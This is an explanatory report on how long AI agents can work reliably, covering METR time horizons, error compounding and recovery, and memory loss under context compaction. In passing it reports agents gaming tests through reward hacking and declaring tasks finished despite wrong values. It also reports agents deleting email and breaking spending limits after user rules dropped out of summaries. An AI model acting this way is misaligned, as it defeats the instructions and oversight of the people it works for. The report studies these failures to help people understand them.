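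The choice of formula seems to matter less than the choice of tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles. It also tests a different formula, which assumes a constant chance of failure per minute of human work, and this ranked the models in much the same order. The horizons from either formula describe how models perform on those puzzles relative to one group of people, rather than fixed properties of the models.

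### Success on delegated work

The research tasks that OpenAI's staff delegate to agents are much closer to a job, and the company records how often an agent succeeds at them without help.

| Length of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates are far below what METR's curve implies. On that curve, the imaginary agent with a 40-hour horizon would succeed on 84% of tasks that take 5.7 hours, the midpoint of the longer band on a logarithmic scale. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI acknowledged in November that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign them than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to do and to check.

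"Without help" is a strict standard. If an agent finishes a task after one correction from a researcher, it may have saved her an afternoon, but the task doesn't count as an unassisted success. This is the right standard for judging whether agents can replace workers, because the company still has to pay someone to make the correction.

Delegated work isn't timed and has no answer key, so OpenAI uses a classifier, a program that sorts records of the work into categories. Its mistakes could matter most where success is rare. Suppose it mislabels one in ten failed tasks and one in ten successful ones. A true success rate of 45% would then be measured as 46%, but a true rate of 4% would be measured as 13%, because nearly all the tasks are failures and a tenth of them would be counted as successes. With errors like these, agents would have been worse in March than the table shows, and would have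 improved more since. A classifier can also miss failures that nobody has noticed yet, such as a subtle mistake in an analysis that may go undetected until someone builds on it.

The mix of tasks also changed over those months. People who see an agent improve start to give it harder work, which holds down the success rate. Suppose that in March 80% of the shorter tasks were routine and 20% were hard, and agents succeeded on 27% of the routine tasks and 7% of the hard ones, or 23% overall. By October they succeed on 70% of routine tasks and 22% of hard ones, but half the tasks are now hard, so the overall rate is 46% instead of the 60% it would have been with the March mix. The success rate can also rise when the agents stay the same, because staff may learn what agents are bad at and stop asking for it. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks.

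Figures in Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon (the document describing the new model) suggest that OpenAI's results are not unique to OpenAI. Ramez Naam calculates that the figures imply an 80% horizon of about nine minutes, which is less time than the clerk needs for one purchase order.

### Are real horizons many times shorter?

Naam, an author and investor, uses these records to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. At 80% success, he gets time horizons of nine minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI. Faisal reports that extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively, which works out to roughly 5 and 11 hours. Naam thinks the original AI 2027, a scenario of very fast progress that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, overstates real ability by a factor of more than 100.

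A rough calculation from OpenAI's two bands supports his figure, but it also shows how much the figure depends on the choice of 80%. The calculation uses the midpoint of each band on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and fits the type of curve METR uses through those two points.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope per doubling | 0.69 | 0.46 | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
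| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 80% horizon for October matches Naam's, but at 50%, the gap between OpenAI's record and a 40-hour horizon is a factor of 18 instead of 41.

The two rows also suggest very different rates of progress. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, a little slower than METR's, while the 80% horizon would take more than a year and a half to double at the rate shown. In this calculation, agents improved a great deal on long tasks and only slightly on short ones. That might happen if many failures had little to do with length. For example, a vague request can ruin a ten-minute task as easily as a five-hour one. But the 80% row is much less reliable than the 50% row, because it extends a line through two points to tasks far shorter than either.

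The strongest reply to Naam is that METR and OpenAI may be basing their hours on different workers. METR's horizons are based on how long tasks take someone with little prior context. In a small experiment with repairs to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. A task that takes an outsider 40 hours could therefore take an insider 2.2 to 8 hours. If OpenAI's bands reflect how long its own researchers would need, this difference alone could account for most or even all of the gap at 50%.

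That would mean METR's measurements are right, but it wouldn't help an employer much, because the agent has to replace an insider. The clerk writes her month-end report in eight hours because she knows which department mislabels its orders and which figures the finance office will question. If a capable outsider would need 40 hours, an agent with a 40-hour horizon has only an even chance of getting the report right. METR likewise warns that an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do eight hours of an experienced professional's daily work.

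Context is probably only part of the explanation. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a definite test of success, while ordinary requests often have neither. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the situation changes while the agent works or whether resources are limited. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, and had particular trouble when they got no clear feedback or had to find information they hadn't been given. METR later found that agents also succeed substantially less often when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it, since code that passes every test can still be unacceptable to a colleague.

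METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, and it doesn't claim that its own horizon applies to all work. Horizons of nine minutes at one company and 40 hours on a benchmark can therefore both be accurate. Naam's criticism applies to people who use the benchmark figure as if it measured work at a company.

For forecasts, the size of the gap matters less than whether it is growing. If real horizons were 41 times shorter but doubled just as fast, they would be about 19 months behind the benchmark. Kwa and colleagues found that agents had improved about as quickly on messy tasks as on tidy ones, and METR has found similar exponential growth in fields outside software. Both findings suggest that the delay is constant, but Naam estimates that the gap between AI 2027 and real work has roughly tripled since June. OpenAI's record fits either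 view, depending on whether one uses the 50% or 80% success rate. The 80% figure is more relevant to a purchasing job, and even that is low for someone who places orders all day.

### Work that no program can check

In its November update, METR also tried to measure agents on work that depends on judgment. In one test, agents designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

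Models are getting better at this kind of work. A year earlier, METR judged every model's evaluation designs "clearly below the bar". It now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", though a design can be competent and still not be worth anyone's time to carry out. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, and a change in verbal grade can't be converted into a doubling time. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

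Progress will probably be slower here. Developers have made models much better at mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check millions of answers quickly and cheaply. Nobody can check the choice of a research direction that way. It may take a year to find out whether the choice was good, and even then people may disagree. Sayash Kapoor, who co-authored the bundle view, welcomed METR's new tests and told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised models fall short on open-ended tasks.

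A program can score only some of the purchasing clerk's work. Matching an invoice to an order is close to one of METR's tasks, because a program can check whether the numbers agree. Vetting a new supplier takes her 12 hours, which is well within the best agents' measured horizon, but no program can score the result when she finishes. She has to decide whether a low price is a bargain or a sign of trouble, partly from what the quality engineer tells her by phone, and the company may not learn whether she was right until the following winter.

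## Do agents repair their mistakes faster than mistakes accumulate?

An agent that ran the company's purchasing for a month would take thousands of steps, and some of them would be wrong. It might mistype a part number, write to the wrong supplier or match an invoice to last month's order. The clerk makes these mistakes too, but if she orders the wrong hinges on Monday, she usually finds out and corrects the order within days. An agent can work for weeks or months only if it also finds and fixes its errors before they cause more.

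### How small errors add up

Suppose each step of a task succeeds independently with the same probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole task. A task of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99.9% reliability per step, a 1,000-step task succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts.

The same formula shows how much a small improvement in accuracy lengthens the tasks an agent can complete. As Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, an agent that gets each step right with probability p can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps with a success rate of s. At 99% accuracy per step, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9%, 693 steps. That gain of 0.9 percentage points would be hardly noticeable on a test of single steps, but it makes the achievable task ten times longer.

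Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, applied this reasoning to METR's results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He measured tasks in human working time instead of steps, and proposed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of it. The chance of success then halves at regular intervals, like the amount of a decaying radioactive substance:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

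Here t is the length of the task and h is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon. An agent with a 40-hour half-life has a 50% chance of completing one week's work and a 25% chance of completing two. Its 80% horizon is about 13 hours, and its 99% horizon is about 35 minutes.

The formula fitted METR's first results fairly well. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, a difference within the margin of error. Ord took the fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

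### What recovery changes

If an agent can repair mistakes, only the ones it doesn't repair count against it. Let e be the share of steps that go wrong, and c the share of those errors that the agent catches and undoes. The chance of success becomes:

(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

If 1% of an agent's steps go wrong and it catches and undoes 99% of those errors, only one step in 10,000 does lasting damage. The agent then completes a 1,000-step task 90% of the time, although it would almost never finish without recovery. If it catches only 90% of its errors, its success rate drops to 37%. Longer tasks require better recovery, so at 10,000 steps the agent must catch 99.9% of its errors to succeed 90% of the time.

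This calculation mainly assumes that the agent can detect its errors and reverse them. It can correct a wrong figure in a draft report, but it can't reverse an order once the supplier has cut the steel. The calculation also assumes that repairs don't introduce new faults and that one mistake doesn't make the next more likely. The agent can't be assumed to detect silent errors, which produce no error message or other signal. If one error in ten is silent and the agent catches 99% of the rest, it completes a 1,000-step task successfully only about a third of the time.

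A longer time horizon can therefore come from fewer mistakes or from better repair. The longest horizon grew about 17-fold between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. An agent that used to catch 80% of its errors could have gained that much by catching just under 99% of them, while making just as many. Nobody knows how much of METR's trend comes from better repair. Gains from better repair may carry over poorly to office work, where mistakes are less likely to produce the error messages and failing tests that programmers rely on.

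A job also differs from a single long task because one wrong order doesn't spoil all the others. Suppose an agent makes two mistakes a day, and each mistake takes five working days to find and fix. About ten mistakes are then outstanding at any time, however long the agent works. But if one mistake in ten is never noticed, the company accumulates one permanent error a week, or 50 in a year of 250 working days.

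### Is the failure rate constant?

METR's repeated runs of GPT-5 provide a test of the half-life formula. Of the tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 passed about a third every time and failed another third every time. If the formula held for each task, GPT-5 would have had a 63% chance of success on even the shortest of them, which take a person 90 minutes. METR usually ran each task six times, and GPT-5 would have passed all six runs on only about 6% of tasks that short. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In METR's data, all the runs in a set had the same result in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent and METR's fitted curve correct.

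An agent that fails the same task every time probably isn't slipping up at random, so more attempts won't help it much.

In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second number, k, to the formula:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the half-life formula. When k is below 1, the risk of failure is highest at the start and falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for the people who tried METR's tasks. For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, the choice of formula matters a great deal at high reliability:

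| Formula | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 160-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life (k = 1) | 13 hours | 35 minutes | 6% |
| Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | 6 hours | 2 minutes | 20% |
| METR's curve (slope of 0.6) | 8 hours | 12 minutes | 23% |

METR's data can't settle which of these is right, and Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

A falling failure rate would help on long runs, because an agent that got through the first day would be less likely to fail on the second. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve as a falling failure rate, even if the rate within each task never falls. Agents fail most of the hard tasks whatever their length, so their successes on long tasks come mainly from the easy ones. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's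 can't even rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

Zhao reanalyzed METR's data using repeated runs because they contain more information. He found no evidence that the failure rate falls as a task goes on, and some signs that it rises for the strongest models. This result depends on the assumption that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than those of a short one.

### Why the same step can become harder

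Zhao tested that assumption on chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step uses the result of the last. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, tried 100 chains eight times each at two lengths. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 when the same 24 steps were followed by 24 more. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, doubling the chain from 48 steps to 96 cut success on the first half by about 31 percentage points. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B, accounted for most of the effect on that model and about half on gpt-oss-20b.

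Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common words, each with a number. On every turn they showed the model one word and asked for the running total of the numbers, so the task required no planning or outside knowledge. When the models answered without reasoning first, all but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

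The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of wrong totals, and measured accuracy on turn 100. The more errors a history contained, the more often the model got the new step wrong, an effect they call self-conditioning. A likely explanation is that language models learn to produce plausible continuations, and a plausible continuation of text full of mistakes contains more mistakes. Larger models handled long histories better, but they were no better at handling the errors in those histories.

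Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, even when every earlier answer was wrong. It also let models do much more in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a later paper on Qwen3 models, suggests another remedy. Models kept their place in a long chain of trivial steps when they wrote out a counter. In another team's test with 196 dependent tool calls, models that had to keep count without writing it down lost their place.

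In a job, it matters that a mistake can stay in the world after the agent has made it, which doesn't happen in these arithmetic tests. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues tested this with newer models in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026). They stopped agents that were filling in plans, such as the meals and venues for a week, after the agents had saved a wrong entry. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then took over from 319 such points.

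When the researchers added a note that identified the mistake and gave the right value, the new agents got 66% of the next few entries right, usually including the faulty one. With an equally long but unhelpful note, they got 51% right. The researchers also rewrote the history so that the earlier agent seemed to have saved the right value, while the plan still held the wrong one. Success then fell to 44%, from 50% with the original history. The new agents could see the correct value in both the helpful note and the rewritten history, but the rewritten history gave them no reason to repair anything.

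### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a cheap model, with error correction, solved a 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle without a mistake. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. A separate call to GPT-4.1 mini handled each move. It received only the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the new position.

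For every move, the system collected answers until one of them was three votes ahead of any other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, a required lead of k votes selects it with probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The researchers saw roughly one wrong answer in 1,000. At that rate, if an answer needs a lead of only one vote, the first answer always wins, and the system has practically no chance of finishing the puzzle without an error. A lead of two votes raises the chance to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The system also threw away answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these often came from confused reasoning. It solved the whole puzzle without a mistake.

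The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so in principle the method could handle far longer tasks. But the steps have to be tiny, because if each call had to produce several moves, whole sequences would rarely match and the cost would rise exponentially with the number of moves per call. The researchers also supplied the strategy, so the model never had to work out what to do.

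Voting fails when a wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, voting until one answer leads by three selects the wrong answer 77% of the time. Voting couldn't have helped GPT-5 on the tasks it failed every time. Voting also requires errors to be largely independent from one sample to the next. They mostly were in the puzzle, although one move took 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason.

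In the clerk's job, an agent could use voting to read the quantity on a blurred delivery note. Voting is less suited to choosing a supplier, because that decision doesn't break down into small questions with one right answer each.

### Errors that nothing signals

*ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a sharp difference between errors that produce a signal and omissions that don't. In the study, 14 models used the same harness to play characters in a computer survival game for seven hours. The characters shared a world where they had to find food, make tools, build shelters and fight.

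Agents usually recovered when the game alerted them to a problem. Every character that ran out of food eventually found some, and every builder whose site the game rejected eventually found a valid one. Some recoveries were very inefficient. MiMo-v2.6-pro received 468 rejections for invalid sites before the game accepted seven of its requests.

Agents did worse when nothing prompted them. Five of them finished all 37 parts of a shelter, which took hundreds of trips to gather and carry materials. The door also needed a lock, made from two pieces of wood and one stone, as the game's guide explained on the same page as the shelter. Three agents fitted one, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra moved on to other activities without one once the progress counter reached 37 out of 37. Lin and colleagues suggest that the counter kept agents on course during construction, while the lock had no counter.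 Five shelters in one run of a game are weak evidence, but the agents neglected other preparations too. Twelve of the 14 filled no more than two of their five equipment slots.

Pakhomov and colleagues measured silent errors on a larger scale. In 1,350 ordinary runs of their planning benchmark, agents declared the task finished 1,074 times. In 393 of those runs, or 37%, the plan contained a wrong value that the system had accepted with a message confirming the entry. The message meant only that the system had saved the value. A purchasing system also confirms an order when the hinges are the wrong ones.

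### Recovery methods and what they miss

The easiest way to catch errors is to test the work automatically. After every step, a program can check that a part number exists, that an order's total matches the quote, or that a changed piece of software still runs. A failed test makes a silent error explicit, and agents usually repair explicit errors. But a test only covers what someone thought to check. If the agent orders a real hinge in the wrong size, the part number and the total can both pass. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that a substantial share of the apparent successes on the SWE-bench software repairs came from weak tests or leaked solutions. An agent may also pass a test by reward hacking.

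A reviewer, either a person or a second agent, can catch some of what tests miss by comparing the work with the original request. The reviewer should have some information or ability that the first agent lacked. Chen and colleagues report that models don't reliably improve their own reasoning without such help. Two reviewers who each miss a tenth of all errors at random will together miss one in a hundred, but two copies of the same model that overlook the same errors may still miss a tenth. A reviewing agent also can't apply a preference that nobody has written down, such as the manager's distrust of a steel supplier.

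Once someone has found an error, the harness can roll the work back to an earlier saved state. This can repair damage even when nobody understands its cause, as long as the saved state is sound. If an unnoticed error happened before the save, the rollback restores that error too. Rolling back also can't unsend an e-mail or recover a payment, because these have already taken effect outside the company's systems.

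The agent's history also has to match the restored state. In a second experiment, on a set of simulated everyday apps called AppWorld, Pakhomov and colleagues stopped an agent just after it had changed a database, then varied whether the change was present and whether the history showed it as a success. When the change was missing, agents completed 45% of tasks if the history showed a failure, but only 28% if it showed a success. A harness that rolls back the database without correcting the history puts the agent in the 28% case.

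The harness can also discard the failed attempt's history and start again from a clean state. This removes earlier errors that may lead to new ones and shortens the remaining task. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of a chain as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate fell back to about the level for short chains. In real work, though, the correct intermediate value is rarely available in advance, so somebody first has to verify the one the agent produced.

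Trying again within the same run is less reliable than starting fresh. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that agents built on small models tend to repeat a call they have just seen fail, so the harness has to make the next attempt different. A fresh start doesn't help with errors the agent makes every time. If each attempt at a task has an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts succeed at least once 87.5% of the time. But if the agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the other half, it still completes only half of them after three attempts at each.

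An agent that fixes a mistake by retrying may still make the same mistake next time. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), agents that had fixed a mistake only by retrying succeeded 52% of the time when they encountered the task again. Agents that had also saved a lesson from the mistake succeeded 77% of the time.

Finally, the agent can ask a person. This is often the only way to find out what an ambiguous request means, or whether the manager would accept a late delivery in return for a lower price. Asking works best before an action that nobody can undo. But an agent that hasn't noticed a problem has no reason to ask about it, so this method misses silent errors too. A company can instead require approval for every order above a certain amount, whether or not the agent has doubts. But if one in a hundred of those orders is wrong, the manager has to read 99 good orders for each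 bad one, and may still miss the bad one.

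## How agents keep track of work that outgrows the context window

If a manager tells a clerk on Monday to stop buying from a supplier, he expects her to remember it in June. An agent can follow that instruction only if its harness includes it in the text sent to the model. Over weeks of work, an agent reads and writes far more than any model can take in at once, so the harness has to leave most of it out.

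### Why a larger window isn't enough

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, ran agents on research and programming tasks with time limits of six or ten hours. In some runs, the harness replaced the agent's history with a summary whenever it reached 160,000 tokens. OpenAI's models averaged 15 to 28 summaries in each of these runs, which implies roughly 2.4 to 4.5 million tokens per run. Even if every run took the full ten hours, that is 240,000 to 450,000 tokens an hour. At that rate, a work month of 167 hours would take 40 to 75 million tokens, but GPT-5.4, one of the models tested, has a window of about one million.

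Purchasing involves less text than programming. Suppose an agent doing the clerk's job handles 60 items a day, and each takes 5,000 tokens for the e-mail, the attached quote, the order history and the agent's reasoning. It would fill a million-token window on the fourth day and need 6.3 million tokens for a month of 21 working days.

Agents can get worse well before a window is full, so a future model with room for all of this might still have trouble. In *No Reset* (2026), agents did a series of software repairs in one session, with the history of earlier repairs still in the window. When the researchers enlarged the window to a million tokens, so that a session could keep up to 900,000 tokens of history, every model did worse. Success fell by 4.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 7.1 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 15.1 for DeepSeek v4 Pro. On another benchmark, a very small window of 32,000 tokens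 also hurt, forcing frequent summaries and cutting accuracy by 2 to 12 points. Two models also wrote more text because they had to work out again what the summaries had left out.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Long-Horizon Embodied Decision-Making via Multimodal Memory Compression*, in which agents toured simulated homes and chose one for a client. Giving the agents ten turns of history improved accuracy by 17% compared with giving them none, but accuracy began to fall beyond 15 turns.

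Long runs fail partly because of the number of dependent steps, not only because of irrelevant text. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) varied the number of dependent steps from 2 to 32 and changed the amount of text separately. Each doubling of the steps cut the odds of success by about 36%. Padding the context with extra text lowered success overall but didn't make it fall faster as the steps increased. With a truncated context, each doubling halved the odds. Agents therefore need some of their history, and a harness that simply cuts off the oldest part may do more harm than one that leaves everything in.

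### Compaction, step by step

Most harnesses use compaction instead, which takes four steps.

1. The harness checks the length of the history after each turn. Compaction usually starts at 90% to 95% of the window, according to Salle and colleagues. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes the other common trigger, a fixed interval of so many turns or tokens.
2. The harness asks for a summary of the work so far, and normally the same model that does the work writes it.
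3. The harness removes the old history. As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, whatever the summary omits no longer reaches the model for the rest of the session.
4. The harness starts a new context with the standing instructions, the summary and a request to continue.

Suppose on Monday, after a bad batch of steel, the manager types, "Never order from supplier X again." The agent has already asked suppliers A, B and X for quotes on steel sheet. It obeys the rule for two days and keeps X out of two smaller orders. On Wednesday the history reaches its limit, and the model writes a good summary of the open work: 14 orders, one disputed invoice, and three quotes due for steel sheet, the cheapest of which the agent must order by Friday. The summary omits the manager's rule because the agent can carry on with this work without it.

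On Friday X's quote is the lowest, so the agent orders from X. The purchasing system confirms the order, so the agent gets no warning of its error. X cuts the steel the following Monday, after which the company can no longer cancel. The next summary lists X as the current supplier of steel sheet, which gives the agent a reason to order from X again. The manager finds out three weeks later, when the warehouse rejects the delivery.

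### How often rules disappear

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) documents this with e-mail. The researchers asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest messages for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards the user wrote only something like "continue", and the agent deleted messages in 30 sessions. The instruction was missing from the summary in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted messages in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions where the instruction had survived (8%).

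Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on rules that included a ban on purchases above $100. No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After one compaction, they broke the rules in 30% of trials, and the spending limit in 43%. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organization, but by only 6 for general safety norms, which models tend to follow without being told. Chen also gave one model the same summary with and without the rule. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it and never when the summary included it. These summaries were very short, though. Violations fell from 28% to 7% when Chen raised the limit from 15 words to 300, so the risk is probably lower in a harness that allows summaries of a page or more.

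Longer summaries lose rules too. One benchmark that Salle and colleagues used asks agents to rebuild a program but forbids them to copy the original, use the internet or derive their version from the original. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth about two, even though the models were explicitly told to include constraints. The number varied widely between models, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting an average of 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.7.

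The researchers also examined 44 real sessions in which programmers worked with an agent. Summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 37% of those about what to leave alone. If each summary had an independent 37% chance of dropping a prohibition such as "Never order from supplier X", the rule would have about a 25% chance of surviving three summaries, because later summaries can't restore what an earlier one left out.

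The best remedy is to keep rules where compaction can't remove them. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, copy every standing instruction to a list and attach the list to each summary. The lists kept 90% to 95% of the instructions, compared with 1% to 12% for the summaries alone. In *Governance Decay*, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, which holds standing instructions that a harness can carry over word for word. The manager's rule was at risk because he typed it into the conversation.

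When an agent summarizes its own summaries, distortions can build up from one round to the next. *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by compacting only original text and discarding earlier compacted text. The method cut the cost of programming tasks by up to half without lowering the success rate.

### When the agent loses its place

A summary can also lose information that the agent needs to finish the task. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run partway and had one of 12 models summarize the history in a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from the summary and finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% when the best model, Claude Opus 5, wrote the summaries.

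This is a harsh test because the agent got only as many further steps as the successful run had used, so one detour could make it fail. Salle and colleagues left more room for detours, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction came at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. But on reproducing research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 with compaction at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 or more.

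How well an agent resumes interrupted work depends largely on whether that work is saved outside the context window. In *CompAct-Bench*, agents resuming a web search finished 53% of the time when they were interrupted a quarter of the way through, but 35% when they were interrupted at three-quarters, because they had more evidence to lose. In programming, success rose from 64% to 86% between the same two points, because the half-finished program was on disk. Even without any summary, agents given the files from the three-quarter point completed 72% of the tasks, compared with 16% when they started over with the same few steps left.

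Agents more often repeated finished work when a summary left out something important, and more often acted without checking when it distorted the goal or a fact. In the clerk's job, a summary might change "B has probably shipped" to "B has shipped", and the agent would stop following up on a delivery that had never left B's warehouse.

### Notes outside the window

Information in external memory survives compaction and the end of a session. Chen and colleagues note in their survey of long-horizon agents that a huge context window alone does not provide this long-term memory.

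Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, distinguish memories of events, facts and procedures. For supplier X, an agent might write one note of each kind:

- Event: "On 3 March, X delivered 40 steel sheets, and the warehouse rejected 12."
- Fact: "The manager doesn't want any orders from X."
- Procedure: "Before sending an order, check the supplier against the blocked list."

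The note about the event stays true, but notes like it pile up. The fact becomes false if the manager changes his mind, and the procedure stops working if the company moves its blocked list to new software.

An agent usually writes a note by calling a tool. A useful note has a date, a source and an identifier, so the agent can correct or delete it later. To find notes, the harness can use an exact key, such as a supplier number, or search for matching words. It can also compare vectors, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. A vector search for "unreliable delivery" might find a note that reads "late again", but it might also return a note about another supplier. The harness can load certain notes at the start of every session, search at every step, or let the agent decide when to search.

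An agent's notes will eventually contradict each other. For the status of a delivery, the agent should usually rely on the newer note. For permissions, the source matters more. If a supplier's salesman writes in June that the manager has approved the supplier again, this shouldn't override what the manager said in March. An agent can only apply such a rule if its notes record where each statement came from.

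### Progress files, version control and subagents

A progress file records what the agent has done, what it is doing and what comes next, so that a new session can continue the work. Nijkamp and colleagues relied on such files in a ten-day research run that reset the main agent's context 47 times. The harness kept each session open until the agent had updated its main progress file. Each new session read that file first, then the decisions made by the person in charge, the plan, the open questions and the experiments under way. The agent rewrote the file instead of adding to it, so it stayed short and current. A separate log kept the history and took precedence if it was newer than the progress file. The agent kept track of its work across all 47 resets, though this was a single run without a comparison.

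Version control serves a similar purpose for the work itself. Programmers use it to save snapshots of a project, with a note on each change. An agent can look up what changed and when without keeping every edit in its context, and it could track a supplier price list in the same way. But snapshots don't show which options the agent rejected or what it meant to do next, unless it writes these down.

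Subagents keep bulky material out of the main agent's context. In Nijkamp's run, the main agent never read more than 40 lines of any log or source file. Instead, 438 other sessions read the rest or did the work and returned summaries. For open-ended work, each of these workers wrote its plan and results in one file, and the main agent wrote the next instructions in another. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes a related technique, context-folding, in which the agent itself branches off to do a subtask and then replaces the whole branch with a short summary.

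### Two memory systems compared

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Remember When It Matters* that agents often ignore information that is still in their context. To address this, the researchers added a second model that reads the latest eight messages at every step. It updates a store of facts and past attempts, then sends the agent a short reminder or does nothing. In one customer-service test, a customer claimed to have Gold status, but the airline's records showed an ordinary member. The agent paid compensation when it worked alone. When the second model was running, it reminded the agent to rely on the records.

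Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 39 of 85 command-line tasks with this help and 32 without it. The stronger Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 37 to 39. The researchers then removed or replaced parts of the system and tested each version with Sonnet 4.5 on 278 customer-service conversations:

| Version | Conversations solved |
|---|---|
| No memory system | 153 |
| Full system | 170 |
| All stored facts and attempts shown at every step | 163 |
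| A reminder at every step, needed or not | 171 |
| Reminders, but no store | 169 |
| Mem0, a general memory product that returns the ten best matches | 169 |

Wu and colleagues prefer an average that gives the three types of customer service equal weight. By that measure, the full system scores 64.3%, and the other memory versions score between 61.0% and 63.5%. But each conversation was run only once, so these differences are too small to tell the versions apart. The version without a store did almost as well as the full system. Since Opus 4.6 wrote the reminders, part of the gain may come from having a stronger model monitor Sonnet. A much smaller helper, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, made a larger Qwen agent slightly worse until the researchers trained the helper for the task.

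*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three roles and keeps the task's state in a record outside their contexts. A manager reads the record and sets one subtask, with criteria for completion. An executor does the subtask in a fresh context, which the harness then discards. An auditor inspects the result without changing anything, and the manager marks work as complete only if the auditor has confirmed it.

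With this harness, Qwen 3.7-Plus passed 92 of 114 tasks that combine desktop programs with the command line, compared with 59 in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. In one task, a dialog box in a network program stopped responding. The agent in Claude Code recognized the problem but kept returning to the box for more than 400 steps. In the new harness, the record listed the failed attempt and the evidence still missing, and later executors went straight to collecting that evidence.

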